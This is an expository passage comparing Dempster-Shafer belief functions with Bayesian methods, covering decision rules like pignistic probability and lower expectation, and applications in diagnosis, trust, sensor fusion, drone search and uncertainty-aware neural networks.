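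No single probability distribution allows both preferences. Preferring red to black means that P(red) > P(black). Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The common choice violates the sure-thing principle, one of Leonard Savage's axioms for Bayesian decisions. In each comparison, both tickets pay the same amount if yellow is drawn, so yellow should not affect the preference.

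Shafer's own decision theory, written in 1982 and published in 2016, doesn't produce the common choice either. He distrusted utilities because you can't say how much a new car is worth to you without first judging how likely you are to lose your licence or fall ill. He proposed scoring each act by the goals it might achieve. As Denœux describes it, the score is the sum, over all goals, of weight × (belief + plausibility that the act achieves the goal). If winning is the only goal and has a weight of 1, red gets 1/3 + 1/3 and black gets 0 + 2/3, so both score 2/3.

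A Bayesian can argue that the common choice is a mistake. Someone who values a black ticket as if the urn held no black balls, and a red-or-yellow ticket as if it held no yellow ones, is imagining two different urns. Suppose she holds both tickets. She pays $1 to exchange black for red, and another $1 to exchange red-or-yellow for black-or-yellow. She is now certain of $88, although her original tickets were certain to pay $90. She can avoid the loss by valuing her tickets together instead of one at a time, but then what she will pay for a ticket depends on what else she holds.

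### Dividing the frame differently

Pignistic probabilities change if you describe the answers in more detail. If you distinguish glossy black balls from matt ones, the 2/3 is split equally among three possibilities, so black gets 4/9 and its ticket is worth $40, more than red. If you distinguish two kinds of yellow ball instead, the black ticket is worth only $20. You have learned nothing about the number of black balls in either case. Denœux cites Wilson's proof that, over all ways of subdividing the frame, the pignistic expectation ranges between the lower and upper expectations. Choosing a frame can therefore affect the decision as much as choosing α.

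The rule can even favour an act that always does worse. Suppose investment A returns $101 whenever investment B returns $99 or $100, and returns $1 or $2 whenever B returns nothing. If you know nothing else and divide the mass equally among each investment's possible returns, A has an expectation of about $35 and B has one of about $66.

Smets's answer was to choose a "betting frame" before converting the belief function to probabilities, but Denœux points out that it is not always clear how to choose it. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) calls the equal division ironic, because people adopt belief functions mainly to avoid such ad hoc principles. A Bayesian would agree, and would keep the probability of black fixed however many kinds of black ball there are. She would add that anyone who needs a probability to act should choose it by thinking about the urn,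 not by counting words for colours. Smets could reply that pignistic probabilities serve only for the decision at hand, and that the belief function still records what the evidence left open.

### Free information that looks harmful

If you choose by lower expectation, you can have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose you can ask whether the ball is yellow before you choose a ticket. If it is yellow, the tickets in each pair pay the same. If it is not, both comparisons become a choice between red and black. You preferred the ticket that includes red in one pair and the one that includes black in the other, so whichever colour you now favour, you have to reverse one preference.

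With Dempster's rule, learning that the ball is not yellow moves the mass of 2/3 to black, so you would then choose black over red. But before you ask, a black ticket is worth $0 to you and a red one $30, so you would pay up to $30 not to hear the answer. With the Fagin-Halpern rule, you would continue to prefer red, but the problem would arise with the other pair, where you would expect to exchange a ticket worth $60 for one worth $30.

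This never happens to a Bayesian who updates by conditioning, because she can always ignore the answer and expects to change her choice only when that would be an improvement. A defender of lower expectation can commit to a plan in advance, but she may then have to choose a ticket she no longer considers best.

Denœux mentions that Teddy Seidenfeld, comparing rules for sequences of decisions, preferred e-admissibility to lower expectation. An act is e-admissible if it is the best available under at least one distribution in the credal set. In the urn example, either colour is e-admissible both before and after you learn that the ball is not yellow, so the rule never requires you to reverse your choice, but it also does not determine which colour to choose.

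### Options that stay unranked

Other rules also leave some options unranked. In Denœux's example, an investor chooses between stocks whose returns depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The masses are 0.4 for scenario 1, 0.2 for "1 or 2", 0.1 for scenario 3 and 0.3 for "1, 2 or 3".

| Stock | Returns in scenarios 1, 2, 3 | Lower | Pignistic | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37, 25, 23 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 35.6 |
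| B | 49, 70, 2 | 30.2 | 43.8 | 54.8 |
| C | 4, 96, 1 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 49.7 |
| D | 22, 76, 25 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

Under interval dominance, one stock ranks above another only if its lower expectation is at least as high as the other's upper expectation. This rule cannot rank any of these four. Maximality instead subtracts the second stock from the first in each scenario and requires the lower expectation of the difference to be at least 0. This puts B above C and D, but leaves A and B unranked because the lower expectation of B minus A is −1.2. Yet B's lower and upper expectations are both higher than A's, so anyone who uses the weighted mix will prefer B, whatever their α.

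In *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, Denœux and Shenoy (2019) deliberately allow incomplete rankings. Their axioms resemble the standard ones for expected utility, but they give each act an interval of utilities. They designed the theory to fit Dempster's rule, which they think Jaffray and Smets neglected, and they let people state their pessimism as a range. A range for α can also settle a choice in the weighted mix. If your α is between 0.6 and 0.8, the black ticket in Ellsberg's urn is worth between $12 and $24, which is less than the red ticket is worth.

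A Bayesian will point out that the investor has to do something with her money, and that leaving options unranked can lead her into a bad series of trades. Under interval dominance or maximality, someone with a red ticket may exchange it for a black one, since she ranks neither above the other. She may then exchange the black ticket for a red one that pays only $89. Both trades are permissible, but together they cost her a dollar if the ball is red. She can refuse the second trade if she remembers her original ticket, although her evidence about the urn has not changed since the first trade.

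## Uses in expert systems, diagnosis, trust and sensor fusion

System builders often use belief functions because they lack some of the probabilities that a Bayesian model requires. A doctor, for example, may know that the evidence supports a group of diseases but not how to divide that support among them.

### Evidence for a group of diseases

Suppose a patient has jaundice because bile is not flowing properly, and there are four possible causes. Hepatitis and cirrhosis affect the liver itself, while a gallstone or pancreatic cancer blocks the flow outside it. A test can show that the problem is inside the liver without favouring either hepatitis or cirrhosis. In *A Method for Managing Evidential Reasoning in a Hierarchical Hypothesis Space*, first published in 1985, Gordon and Shortliffe (2008) proposed using Dempster-Shafer theory for this kind of evidence.

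Say that one test supports a cause inside the liver to degree 0.6, and that a second, independent test counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. Dempster's rule gives these masses:

| Set of causes | Mass |
|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.18 |
| Anything but hepatitis | 0.28 |
| Any of the four | 0.12 |

The belief in cirrhosis is 0.42, although neither test supported cirrhosis alone. A Bayesian can also represent a test that favours a group, by giving every disease in the group the same likelihood, but she needs a prior for each of the four causes to get a probability for cirrhosis. If her likelihoods are proportional to the plausibilities, that probability is 0.48 when the causes are equally common, and 0.23 when cirrhosis has a prior of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each. Doctors usually have some idea of how common each disease is, and the belief-function analysis often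 leaves this information out.

Allowing evidence for every possible group would also make the calculation unmanageable when there are many diseases. Gordon and Shortliffe therefore used only groups that doctors recognise, arranged in a tree. They had to approximate evidence against a single disease, because a group such as "anything but hepatitis" is not in the jaundice tree.

### Why Bayesian networks became the usual choice

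Many builders of expert systems once thought probability impractical. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) attribute this to worries that a complex application would need a huge joint distribution and that a program would have to calculate with it efficiently. Bayesian networks and local computation addressed both problems.

Their main example is a network for diagnosing newborn babies who are blue from lack of oxygen. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had to make a first diagnosis from information other hospitals gave by telephone. A hand-written algorithm was right in 76 percent of 400 cases, compared with 64 percent for the hospital's own doctor and 45 percent for the referring paediatrician. But it handled missing data poorly, as well as differences in how observers described the same sign.

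The network has 20 variables, and experts supplied 230 numbers for it. A full joint distribution would need about 3.5 billion numbers if each variable had three possible values. The experts also estimated how often reports were wrong, such as 5 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives for one sign, a thickened heart wall. A report of this sign raises the probability of one disease, a blocked valve between the heart and the lungs, from 22 to 64 percent.

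Local computation works for belief functions too, so speed does not fully explain the success of these networks. They could also learn from records. Great Ormond Street had data on nearly 600 babies, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how to use such data to revise the experts' estimates and find those that conflict with experience. Masses are harder to check this way, because a medical record may eventually show which disease a baby had, but not how much of the evidence supported a group of diseases and nothing more specific.

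### Finding a broken component

Much engineering knowledge is already in logical form, because a circuit diagram specifies what each component does when it works. Anrig and Kohlas (2002), in *Model-Based Reliability and Diagnostic*, use an argumentation system to analyse a device that sounds an alarm when the power fails. Two components, A and B, each send a signal if the power is off. A third component, C, sounds the alarm if it receives a signal from either. A broken component sends nothing. A and B each work with probability 0.99 and C with probability 0.95, independently.

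Let *okA* mean that A works and x1 that it sends a signal, with *okB* and x2 for B. The knowledge base is:

- okA → (x1 ↔ ¬power), and ¬okA → ¬x1
- okB → (x2 ↔ ¬power), and ¬okB → ¬x2
- okC → (alarm ↔ x1 ∨ x2), and ¬okC → ¬alarm

Now suppose the power fails and the alarm stays silent. Only these scenarios are consistent with that:

| Broken components | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only C | 0.049005 |
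| C and at least one of A and B | 0.000995 |
| A and B, but not C | 0.000095 |
| Total | 0.050095 |

The minimal explanations of the silence are that C has failed or that A and B both have. The support for C being broken is 0.05/0.050095, or 0.998. The support for A being broken is 0.012, only slightly above its initial value of 0.01.

The same calculation gives the device's reliability before it is installed. The scenarios that explain a silent alarm are exactly those in which the design does not guarantee an alarm, so it guarantees one with probability 1 − 0.050095 = 0.949905. Anrig and Kohlas describe reliability and diagnosis as dual problems for this reason. The Fribourg group had software called ABEL for such calculations.

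A Bayesian calculation gives the same 0.998 from the same numbers, because each component's condition is an assumption with an assigned probability. The result doesn't depend on how often the power fails, because someone has observed the failure.

The approaches differ when you don't know what broken components do. Anrig and Kohlas also consider this case, which amounts to deleting the second rule in each line. The probability that the device is guaranteed to sound an alarm during a power failure is still 0.950. But the probability that it is guaranteed to sound an alarm then and at no other time falls from 0.950 to 0.931, because any broken component might now cause a false alarm. An engineer can calculate these probabilities without estimating how often each type of failure produces a signal.

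Using this model for diagnosis is riskier. Suppose the alarm sounds while the power is on. At least one component must then be broken. The prior probability of that is 0.068905, so the support for C being broken is 0.05/0.068905 = 0.73. A Bayesian gets this number only by assuming that every broken component causes a false alarm. If a broken A or B sends a false signal half the time, and a broken C sounds the alarm only one time in 100, the probability that C is broken is just 0.05. An engineer who followed the degrees of support would replace C and probably still have a faulty alarm.

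### Trust and links between documents

Similar rules can describe how trust passes from one person to another. Rolf Haenni and Jacek Jonczyk applied probabilistic argumentation to public keys, which are published codes that let anyone check a person's digital signature. It can be hard to know whose key it is. Suppose Betty has vouched for Carol's key by signing it. If the signature is really Betty's and she checks keys carefully, Carol's key is genuine. If these two conditions are independent and have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the support for the key being genuine is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

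A Bayesian would also want to know how often impostors publish keys in Carol's name and how often careless people sign those keys. An attacker can change these rates at will, which is a good reason to leave them out. The 0.72 does not depend on them, but it assumes that nobody has bribed Betty.

Picard used the same kind of model to improve document search. A document may be relevant in its own right, or because it links to another relevant document. He also suggested ranking documents by their degrees of support, as an alternative to PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine. PageRank scores a page by how often someone who follows links at random would visit it. With Picard's approach, each user could have a personal ranking.

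Cetin and Bingol generalised Picard's model to any network, including the three people who might infect each other in the earlier example. Exact calculation is too slow for large networks, so they developed an approximation called ERank. It repeatedly updates every node i from its neighbours j:

support(i) = 1 − (1 − p(i)) × [ 1 − d × ( 1 − the product of (1 − support(j) × l(j, i)) over all neighbours j ) ]

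Here p(i) is the probability that node i has the property independently of its neighbours, and l(j, i) is the probability that the link from j passes the property on. The number d, between 0 and 1, reduces the neighbours' contribution because their evidence may overlap. All supports start at 0, and each round after the first includes paths one link longer. In the disease network, setting d to 0.95 gives person 1 a support of 0.5127, almost exactly the correct value.

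### Ranking people in the news

Cetin and Bingol tested ERank on a network of 5,249 people who appeared in 21,578 Reuters news articles from 1987. The network has 7,528 links, each joining two people who appeared in the same article. Cetin and Bingol interpreted a link as one person influencing another. Each person started with a probability of 1/5,249 of being influential, and each link passed influence on with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2.

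To check the ranking, they looked up which of these people had a page in the English Wikipedia about 20 years later. There were 1,440. A good ranking should separate them from the rest, so Cetin and Bingol took every pair in which only one person had a page and added up the distances between their positions. The table compares each total with the average for random rankings:

| Method | What it measures | Total distance, compared with random |
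|---|---|---|
| ERank, best settings | Approximate degree of support | 4.6% higher |
| Closeness | How near a person is to everyone else | 4.4% higher |
| Article count | Number of articles that mention the person | 3.9% higher |
| Degree | Number of links | 3.4% higher |
| Betweenness | How often a person lies between others | 3.1% higher |
| PageRank | Visits by a random walker | 1.7% higher |

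ERank came first, but barely ahead of closeness. Cetin and Bingol showed that every method did better than 10,000 random rankings, but that comparison doesn't test whether ERank is better than closeness. They also tried ERank with many settings and PageRank with only one. The measure counts distance but not direction, so reversing a ranking would give the same total.

ERank's top result in ranking people used a d of 0.3, and Cetin and Bingol noted that the values of d that ranked people best were much lower than those that best approximated degrees of support. So even if ERank ranks people well, this is little evidence that degrees of support measure influence.

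They acknowledged that English Wikipedia is a biased measure of importance, and that undirected links may have put PageRank at a disadvantage. They had to turn each edge into two links, one each way, which creates cycles. They did not use a Bayesian network because it does not allow such cycles. Apart from this restriction, a Bayesian model of spreading influence would need much the same numbers.

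### Opinions in subjective logic

Systems that pass on trust need a compact way to express how much someone believes and how much they leave open. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, proposed a format called an opinion, which is the basis of his subjective logic. An opinion about a proposition x consists of four numbers:

- belief, b = Bel(x)
- disbelief, d = Bel(not x)
- uncertainty, u = Pl(x) − Bel(x)
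- relative atomicity, a, the share of the uncertainty that counts towards x when you need a single probability

The first three always sum to 1, so you can draw an opinion as a point in a triangle. Ordinary probabilities lie along the edge where u is 0, whose ends represent certain truth and certain falsehood. An opinion reduces to the single probability b + a × u.

Given the witness's evidence about the burglary, the opinion that Alice did it has b = 0.5, d = 0 and u = 0.5. Jøsang chooses a so that b + au equals Smets's pignistic probability, which was 0.717 for Alice, so a = (0.717 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43. The opinion is easier to handle than the full mass function, but it omits how the remaining 0.5 is divided between "Alice or Carol" and "anyone".

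The fourth number, a, serves as a prior. With no evidence, u = 1 and the single probability equals a. For Betty's report, setting a to 1/2 gives the pignistic probability of 0.95. Setting it to 0.05, the prior probability of a fallen limb, gives 0.905, which is the Bayesian answer if Betty, when unreliable, reports a fallen limb 5 percent of the time.

Jøsang stresses that an opinion always belongs to a particular person. He rejects the interpretation of belief and plausibility as bounds, because nobody can be certain of bounds on a real event's probability any more than of the probability itself. He calls a mass function "dogmatic" if it assigns no mass to the whole frame, as both doctors' functions do in Zadeh's example, and considers such functions unnatural in practice.

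In *Towards Argumentation with Symbolic Dempster-Shafer Evidence*, Tang, Hang and colleagues use belief, disbelief and uncertainty in arguments built from the reports of people trusted to different degrees. Their method keeps the statements behind each conclusion as well as the numbers, so a decision-maker can see why the conclusion was reached.

One of their examples also shows how easily conflict can distort the result. With a bridge and a road in place of their letters, one source gives these masses:

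- The bridge is open: 0.4
- The bridge is closed but the road is clear: 0.6

The other source gives 0.2 and 0.5 to the same two statements, and 0.3 to "the road is blocked". To judge whether the whole route is open, we multiply the two sources' masses. This puts 0.5 on contradictions, 0.42 on cases where the bridge or the road is shut, and 0.08 on cases that leave the question undecided. Tang and colleagues count the contradictions as evidence against the route, which gives a disbelief of 0.92. Removing them and rescaling the rest, as Dempster's rule does, gives 0.84. Half of the mass reflects only disagreement between the sources, so it should not count against the route.

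### Two sensors and a die

Sensor evidence often supports a set of possibilities rather than just one. A camera may show that a vehicle has tracks but not whether it is a tank or a bulldozer. Dempster's rule can combine this evidence with a report that the vehicle is armed. The rule is suitable if each sensor provides independent evidence about the same vehicle, but it can fail if the sensors instead measure how often different events occur.

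Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning*, compared belief functions with a second-order Bayesian method on a sensor fusion problem. One sensor observes many throws of a die and reports only whether each is odd or even. Another observes a separate series of throws of the same die and reports only whether each is small (1 to 3) or large (4 to 6). Each sensor reports its two outcomes equally often. The problem is to work out what to expect on the next throw.

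Fung and Chong turned each long record into a belief function with a mass of 0.5 on each of its two outcomes. Combining these with Dempster's rule gives a mass of 0.25 to each of {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 6} and {5}. The belief and plausibility of rolling a two are therefore both 0.25. But a fair die would also produce these records, and its probability of landing on two is 1/6. The records are compatible with any probability of a two from 0 to 0.5.

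The Bayesian method considers every possible set of probabilities for the six faces. Fung and Chong first allowed only multiples of 1/6 and treated all sets as equally likely beforehand. After a very large number of throws, 30 sets remain. Sixteen give a two a probability of 0, nine give 1/6, four give 1/3 and one gives 1/2. The average probability of a two is 1/9, so this method does not recover the fair die either. But it keeps the full range of possibilities, and you can include your experience of ordinary dice in the prior.

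Fung and Chong attributed the failure of Dempster's rule to both records coming from the same die, although the throws are independent. Halpern and Fagin's distinction also explains the failure, since the 0.5 values are measured frequencies but the rule treats them as separate pieces of evidence about a single throw.

### A drone with two maps

*Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi, 2025) describes a system that uses both Dempster-Shafer theory and Bayesian probability to help a drone search an area and keep track of what it finds. The drone has to revisit moving targets before it loses them, but also explore places it has not seen recently.

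Its first map is a grid whose cells each have a mass for "there is a target here", a mass for "there is no target here", and an uncommitted remainder. Each report from the simulated sensor assigns at most 0.7 to "target" or 0.3 to "no target", and both numbers fall with distance from the drone. Seeing nothing is weaker evidence because trees, for example, can hide a target. Dempster's rule combines each report with the existing map.

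For example, a cell that the drone has never observed has masses of 0 and 0. If the drone looks straight down and sees nothing, they become 0 and 0.3. If it then detects a target there, the conflict is 0.21, and rescaling gives 0.62 for a target, 0.11 for no target and 0.27 uncommitted. (This ignores the change in old evidence between the two looks.)

Old evidence spreads out, since targets can move. At each step, each cell divides its mass for a target equally among itself and its eight neighbours, so a mass of 0.7 in a single cell becomes about 0.08 in each of nine cells. The mass for "no target" becomes the geometric mean of the values in the same nine cells, which is 0 if any of those values is 0. An area that the drone has found empty therefore shrinks from the edges inward, which is appropriate if a target could enter from outside.

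The second map is Bayesian. It starts with the expected number of targets divided by the number of cells, and updates each cell by Bayes' theorem. For each cell within the sensor's range, the system then calculates a quantity called free energy:

F = the sum of q(x) × ln( q(x) / p(x) ) over "target" and "no target" − ln P(observation)

Here q is the pignistic probability from the first map and p is the posterior from the second. The sum measures how much the maps disagree, and the last term measures how surprising the observation is. The drone moves 50 metres towards the cell with the lowest F, then repeats the calculation.

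The two maps can differ greatly. Suppose the drone expects seven targets in a grid of 580 by 380 cells, the size that Schubert and colleagues used to measure the program's speed. The prior for each cell is then about 0.00003. If the sensor reports a target directly below, the first map, which had no evidence for that cell, now gives a target there a mass of 0.7 and a pignistic probability of 0.85. The Bayesian posterior is only 0.00007, and it takes 13 such reports to raise it above one half.

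This is because Bayes' theorem requires a false-alarm rate, the probability that the sensor reports a target in an empty cell. Schubert and colleagues set this to 1 minus the probability of a report when there is a target, or 0.3. But they also assume that the simulated sensor never reports a target that isn't there. With a false-alarm rate of 0, a single report would raise the posterior to 1. The first map does not require a false-alarm rate, but someone still has to judge that 0.7 is the right mass for a report.

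The first map can also distinguish a cell the drone has never observed from one with strong but conflicting evidence. However, converting the masses to pignistic probabilities before choosing a route removes this difference, because masses of 0 and 0 and masses of 0.4 and 0.4 both give a probability of 0.5.

In a 500-second simulation with three moving and four stationary targets, the drone alternated between following targets and exploring. With ten drones, each step took 0.12 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for real use. Schubert and colleagues judged the drone's behaviour from its path and pictures of the maps. They did not compare it with a drone that used only a Bayesian map, so the simulation does not show whether the belief functions improved the search.

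## Belief functions in neural networks and language models

A neural network that sorts images into classes usually gives each class a score s, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(class k) = exp(s_k) / the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Scores of 0 and 0 for "cat" and "dog" give probabilities of 0.5 each, and so do scores of 10 and 10. If high scores reflect a lot of evidence, softmax discards that information. Someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell whether the picture could easily be either animal or is unlike anything in the training data.

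Language models have the same problem, because they use softmax to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, imagine a model that has to continue "Joe likes to play" and gives "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of 0.5 each. Two very different mass functions fit that output:

| | {baseball} | {basketball} | {baseball, basketball} |
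|---|---|---|---|
| Joe likes both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The model does not know which he likes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows, but the belief in "baseball" is 0.5 in the top row and 0 in the bottom one. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance or ambiguity, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge.

Bayesian methods can also distinguish ambiguity from lack of knowledge. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its internal weights, so you can sample several versions of the network and compare their predictions. If every version gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, the picture is ambiguous, whereas a split between versions that give cat a probability near 1 and versions that give dog a probability near 1 indicates that the network lacks knowledge. A deep ensemble allows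 a similar comparison between several separately trained networks. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) fell as the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguity or noise in the data) stayed roughly constant. Running many networks takes a lot of computation, however, and belief functions are meant to give a similar result with only one.

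### Networks that predict beliefs for sets

In *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023, published at a conference in 2025), Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues replace the softmax with outputs for selected sets of classes, one per set. They cannot use every set, since 100 classes form about 10^30 sets, so they look for classes that are easy to confuse. They run the training images through an existing network, compress its internal features to three dimensions and draw an ellipsoid around 95 percent of each class. Each individual class gets an output, and so do the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most. Choosing the sets this way takes two minutes for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an hour for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

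For a picture of a cat, the target belief is 1 for every chosen set that contains "cat" and 0 for the others. If t(A) is the target for a set A and b(A) is the network's output, training minimises

the average over sets of −[ t(A) × log b(A) + (1 − t(A)) × log(1 − b(A)) ]

plus small penalties for negative masses and for masses that sum to more than 1. After training, the program sets any remaining negative masses to 0 and gives the whole frame whatever is left over.

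Suppose the outputs for a new picture are 0.3 for {cat}, 0.2 for {dog}, 0.9 for {cat, dog} and 0 for everything else. The mass on {cat, dog} is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all ten classes. The pignistic probability of a cat is 0.3 + 0.4/2 + 0.1/10 = 0.51, so the prediction is "cat". The belief for {cat} is 0.3 and the plausibility is 0.8, and Manchingal and colleagues use the difference of 0.5 to measure epistemic uncertainty.

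The loss does not reward the network for leaving mass on a set, though. If 60 percent of the pictures that look like this one show cats and the rest show dogs, the outputs with the lowest average loss are 0.6 for {cat}, 0.4 for {dog} and 1 for the pair. The pair then has no mass, so a perfectly trained network would predict an ordinary probability distribution. Any uncommitted mass comes from imperfect training. Such mass may well appear more often where training data are scarce, but only experiments can show whether it does.

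Manchingal and colleagues compared their method with two Bayesian networks, two kinds of ensemble and a standard network. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, scenery | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5% | 0.048 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.9 ms |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 92.7% | 0.048 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 13,164 ms |
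| Epistemic neural network (ensemble of 3) | 91.6% | 0.056 | 92.8% | 85.7% | 3.1 ms |
| Bayesian, Laplace Bridge | 90.0% | 0.059 | 88.1% | 82.2% | 7.1 ms |
| Bayesian, function-space | 80.3% | 0.052 | 80.6% | 74.3% | 340 ms |
| Standard network | 92.1% | 0.067 | 93.1% | 87.8% | 1.9 ms |

The calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a method is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar picture (of house numbers or scenery) than about a random familiar one. The random-set network also had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, at 79.9 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for the deep ensemble. On a set of unfamiliar images designed to fool ImageNet classifiers, its AUROC was 60 percent and the ensemble's was 55 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

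The comparison favours the new method in some ways. The method's inventors ran the comparison and deliberately did not tune each rival. They trained every model from scratch for the same number of rounds (except on ImageNet, where all started from existing weights), and noted that their figures for the rivals might therefore differ from those in the original papers. For their own method, they tested different numbers of sets on CIFAR-10 and used the number that gave the best accuracy. The time given for the deep ensemble can hardly be right, since five networks that take 1.9 milliseconds each should need about 10 milliseconds.

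It is also unclear how much belief functions contributed to detecting unfamiliar pictures. The uncertainty measure listed for that comparison is the entropy, or spread, of the pignistic probabilities, which is the same for both rows of the baseball example. The average gap between belief and plausibility grew from 0.007 on CIFAR-10 to 0.26 on house numbers and 0.59 on scenery, but on the harder ImageNet test it rose only from 0.24 to 0.27. Manchingal (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, notes that methods are hard to compare because they use different measures of uncertainty, and proposes a common measure.

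A cheaper approach is to predict only the plausibility of each class, so that ten classes need ten numbers instead of 1,024 masses. Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, adapt a classifier of this kind to quantum circuits. Its loss is

λ × (squared distance from the targets) − (1 − λ) × log(plausibility of the true class)

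The last term does not penalise high plausibilities for several classes at once, so a smaller λ produces vaguer predictions. This can make a known tie look like ignorance. Suppose half the pictures of some kind show cats, half show dogs, and λ is 0.5. The average loss is lowest when each animal has a plausibility of 0.81. These add up to 1.62, so {cat, dog} must have a mass of 0.62, however many pictures the network has seen. With λ at 1, the plausibilities would be 0.5 each and {cat, dog} would have no mass.

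### Layers that combine evidence

Other networks produce several mass functions for the same input and combine them. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, a paper from October 2026, uses three "heads", which are small output networks that all read the same image features. Each head produces an amount of evidence e for each class, and if E is the total and W is the number of classes, its masses are

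m(class i) = e_i / (E + W)

m(whole frame) = W / (E + W)

If there are ten classes, with 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the others, "cat" has a mass of 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is uncommitted.

Sulc combines the heads with Yager's rule, which moves conflict to the whole frame, because Dempster's rule causes problems during training. A network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps. The size of each step depends on the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as a weight changes. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − K, where K is the conflict, so its gradient contains a term divided by (1 − K)². When the heads disagree strongly, K approaches 1 and this term can become enormous.

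For example, suppose one head assigns a mass of 0.9999 to "cat", another assigns 0.9999 to "dog", and each leaves the rest uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives each animal a mass of almost exactly 0.5. If the second head's mass on "dog" falls to 0.9998, the combined mass on "cat" rises to 0.67. Under Yager's rule, it rises by only 0.0001. Sulc calculates that the largest gradient under Dempster's rule grows from 1.33 when the conflict is 0.25 to about 5,000 when it is 0.9998, while under Yager's rule it never exceeds 1.

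The usual remedy is to stop 1 − K from falling below a tiny fixed value. Sulc objects that this has no meaning in terms of evidence, but it worked well in his own experiment. He trained each system five times on CIFAR-10 and tested it on seven unfamiliar datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 94.2% | 0.043 | 95.4% |
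| Dempster's rule, with the fixed limit | 94.3% | 0.042 | 91.2% |
| Evidential deep learning | 94.0% | 0.050 | 89.5% |
| Softmax, with an energy score | 94.3% | 0.036 | 86.3% |
| Yager's rule | 94.3% | 0.036 | 86.0% |

The ensemble was clearly best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Dempster's rule beat Yager's. The heads rarely disagreed much, with an average conflict of only 0.022, so the instability had little chance to affect the results. The energy score is based on the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by, so it recovers some of the information that softmax discards. It did as well as Yager's rule without using belief functions. Yager's rule took 14 percent longer. Sulc does not report whether he tuned the other methods, and the softmax row reuses the network he trained with Yager's rule.

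Sulc's main argument for Yager's rule is that people can read the uncommitted mass directly. He used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 50 people had labelled each picture. For the 10% of pictures on which these people disagreed most, the average uncommitted mass was 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's. Both rules ranked the pictures about equally well. But pictures that people disagree on are ambiguous, and more training data would not settle what they show. An uncommitted mass that rises with ambiguity therefore mixes ambiguity with missing evidence, which a mass function was supposed to keep apart. Sulc's formula does calculate conflict and missing evidence as separate terms before adding them, so a program could report both.

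Dempster's rule handles this case worse. With the two heads at 0.9999, it leaves only 0.00005 uncommitted, so the strong disagreement looks like a well-supported tie. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026), also from October, nevertheless prefers it to Yager's rule, arguing that rescaling penalises conflicting evidence, such as cheerful words in a sarcastic tone. But rescaling removes the conflict from the result, so a program has to record K separately to detect the sarcasm.

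Sulc's heads are not independent either, because they take the same features as input. He gave the network a way to discount unreliable heads, then corrupted the features for one of them. The network still assigned that head a reliability of 0.99995.

### Evidential deep learning and its critics

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, is partly a belief-function method and partly a Bayesian one. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. You can interpret these amounts either as a mass function, using the same formula as Sulc, or as a Dirichlet distribution, which is a second-order distribution over all the ways to divide probability among the classes.

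With two classes, cat and dog, and no evidence for either, the uncommitted mass is 2/(0 + 2) = 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, it is 2/(98 + 2) = 0.02. The mean probability of each class is 0.5 in both cases. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on the probability of a cat, then sees 49 cats and 49 dogs, arrives at the same Dirichlet distribution as the network with 49 units for each class. The network's evidence values, however, come from training to minimise a loss rather than from counting animals.

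Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show why this matters. Most of the losses in use have a term for accuracy and a term, with a weight λ, that pulls the output back towards a state of no evidence. Shen and colleagues prove that several popular losses of this kind all push the network towards the same fixed target:

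evidence for class k = P(class k | input) / λ

The evidence for all classes adds up to 1/λ, so for ten classes the uncommitted mass is 10/(10 + 1/λ). This is 0.09 if the designer sets λ to 0.01 and 0.5 if she sets it to 0.1. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so adding more would not change the uncommitted mass.

Their experiments supported this. Training networks on more data improved accuracy but hardly changed the epistemic uncertainty. The measured aleatoric uncertainty also varied with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

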